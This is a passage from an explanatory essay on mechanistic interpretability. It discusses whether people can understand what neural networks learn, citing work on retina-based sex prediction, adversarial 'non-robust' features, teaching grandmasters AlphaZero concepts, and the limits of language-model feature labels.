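Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied this approach to the disputed networks in 2024 and found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The approach succeeded there, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

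### Properties that nobody has a word for

All of this assumes that people can understand what a network has learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "explanatory optimism". The strong version is that, given enough time and good tools, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. The weak version is that they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak version is true, but they don't argue for that version or define the class of systems.

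In 2023, the philosopher Florian Boge suggested that a network might succeed because it tracks real properties that scientists have no concept for. He called this an "actually smart Hans", in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. With such a network, researchers could find the part that represents a property and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

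Networks sometimes use properties that people had not noticed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained one to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors hadn't known was possible. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network had a 97% chance of telling which was which.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a classifier mislabeled them, for example, labeling a dog as a cat, although people saw no difference. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with the wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs.

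Neither result rules out people learning the missing concepts. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach some from the chess program AlphaZero. They extracted directions from its activations, found positions that illustrated each one, and showed four grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in those positions. All four then did better on new positions. This supports the weak version of optimism, but Schut's team had kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which may have excluded the hardest ones.

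The high share of features with readable labels is also poor evidence for optimism, because a language model asked to describe a feature will always produce a phrase in ordinary language, even when no phrase fits well. If the description scores poorly, the feature may mix several things, the model may have described it badly, or there may be no word for it. Researchers could look into the last possibility by showing people many examples of when the feature is active, without describing the feature, and testing whether they learn to predict its activation on new examples.
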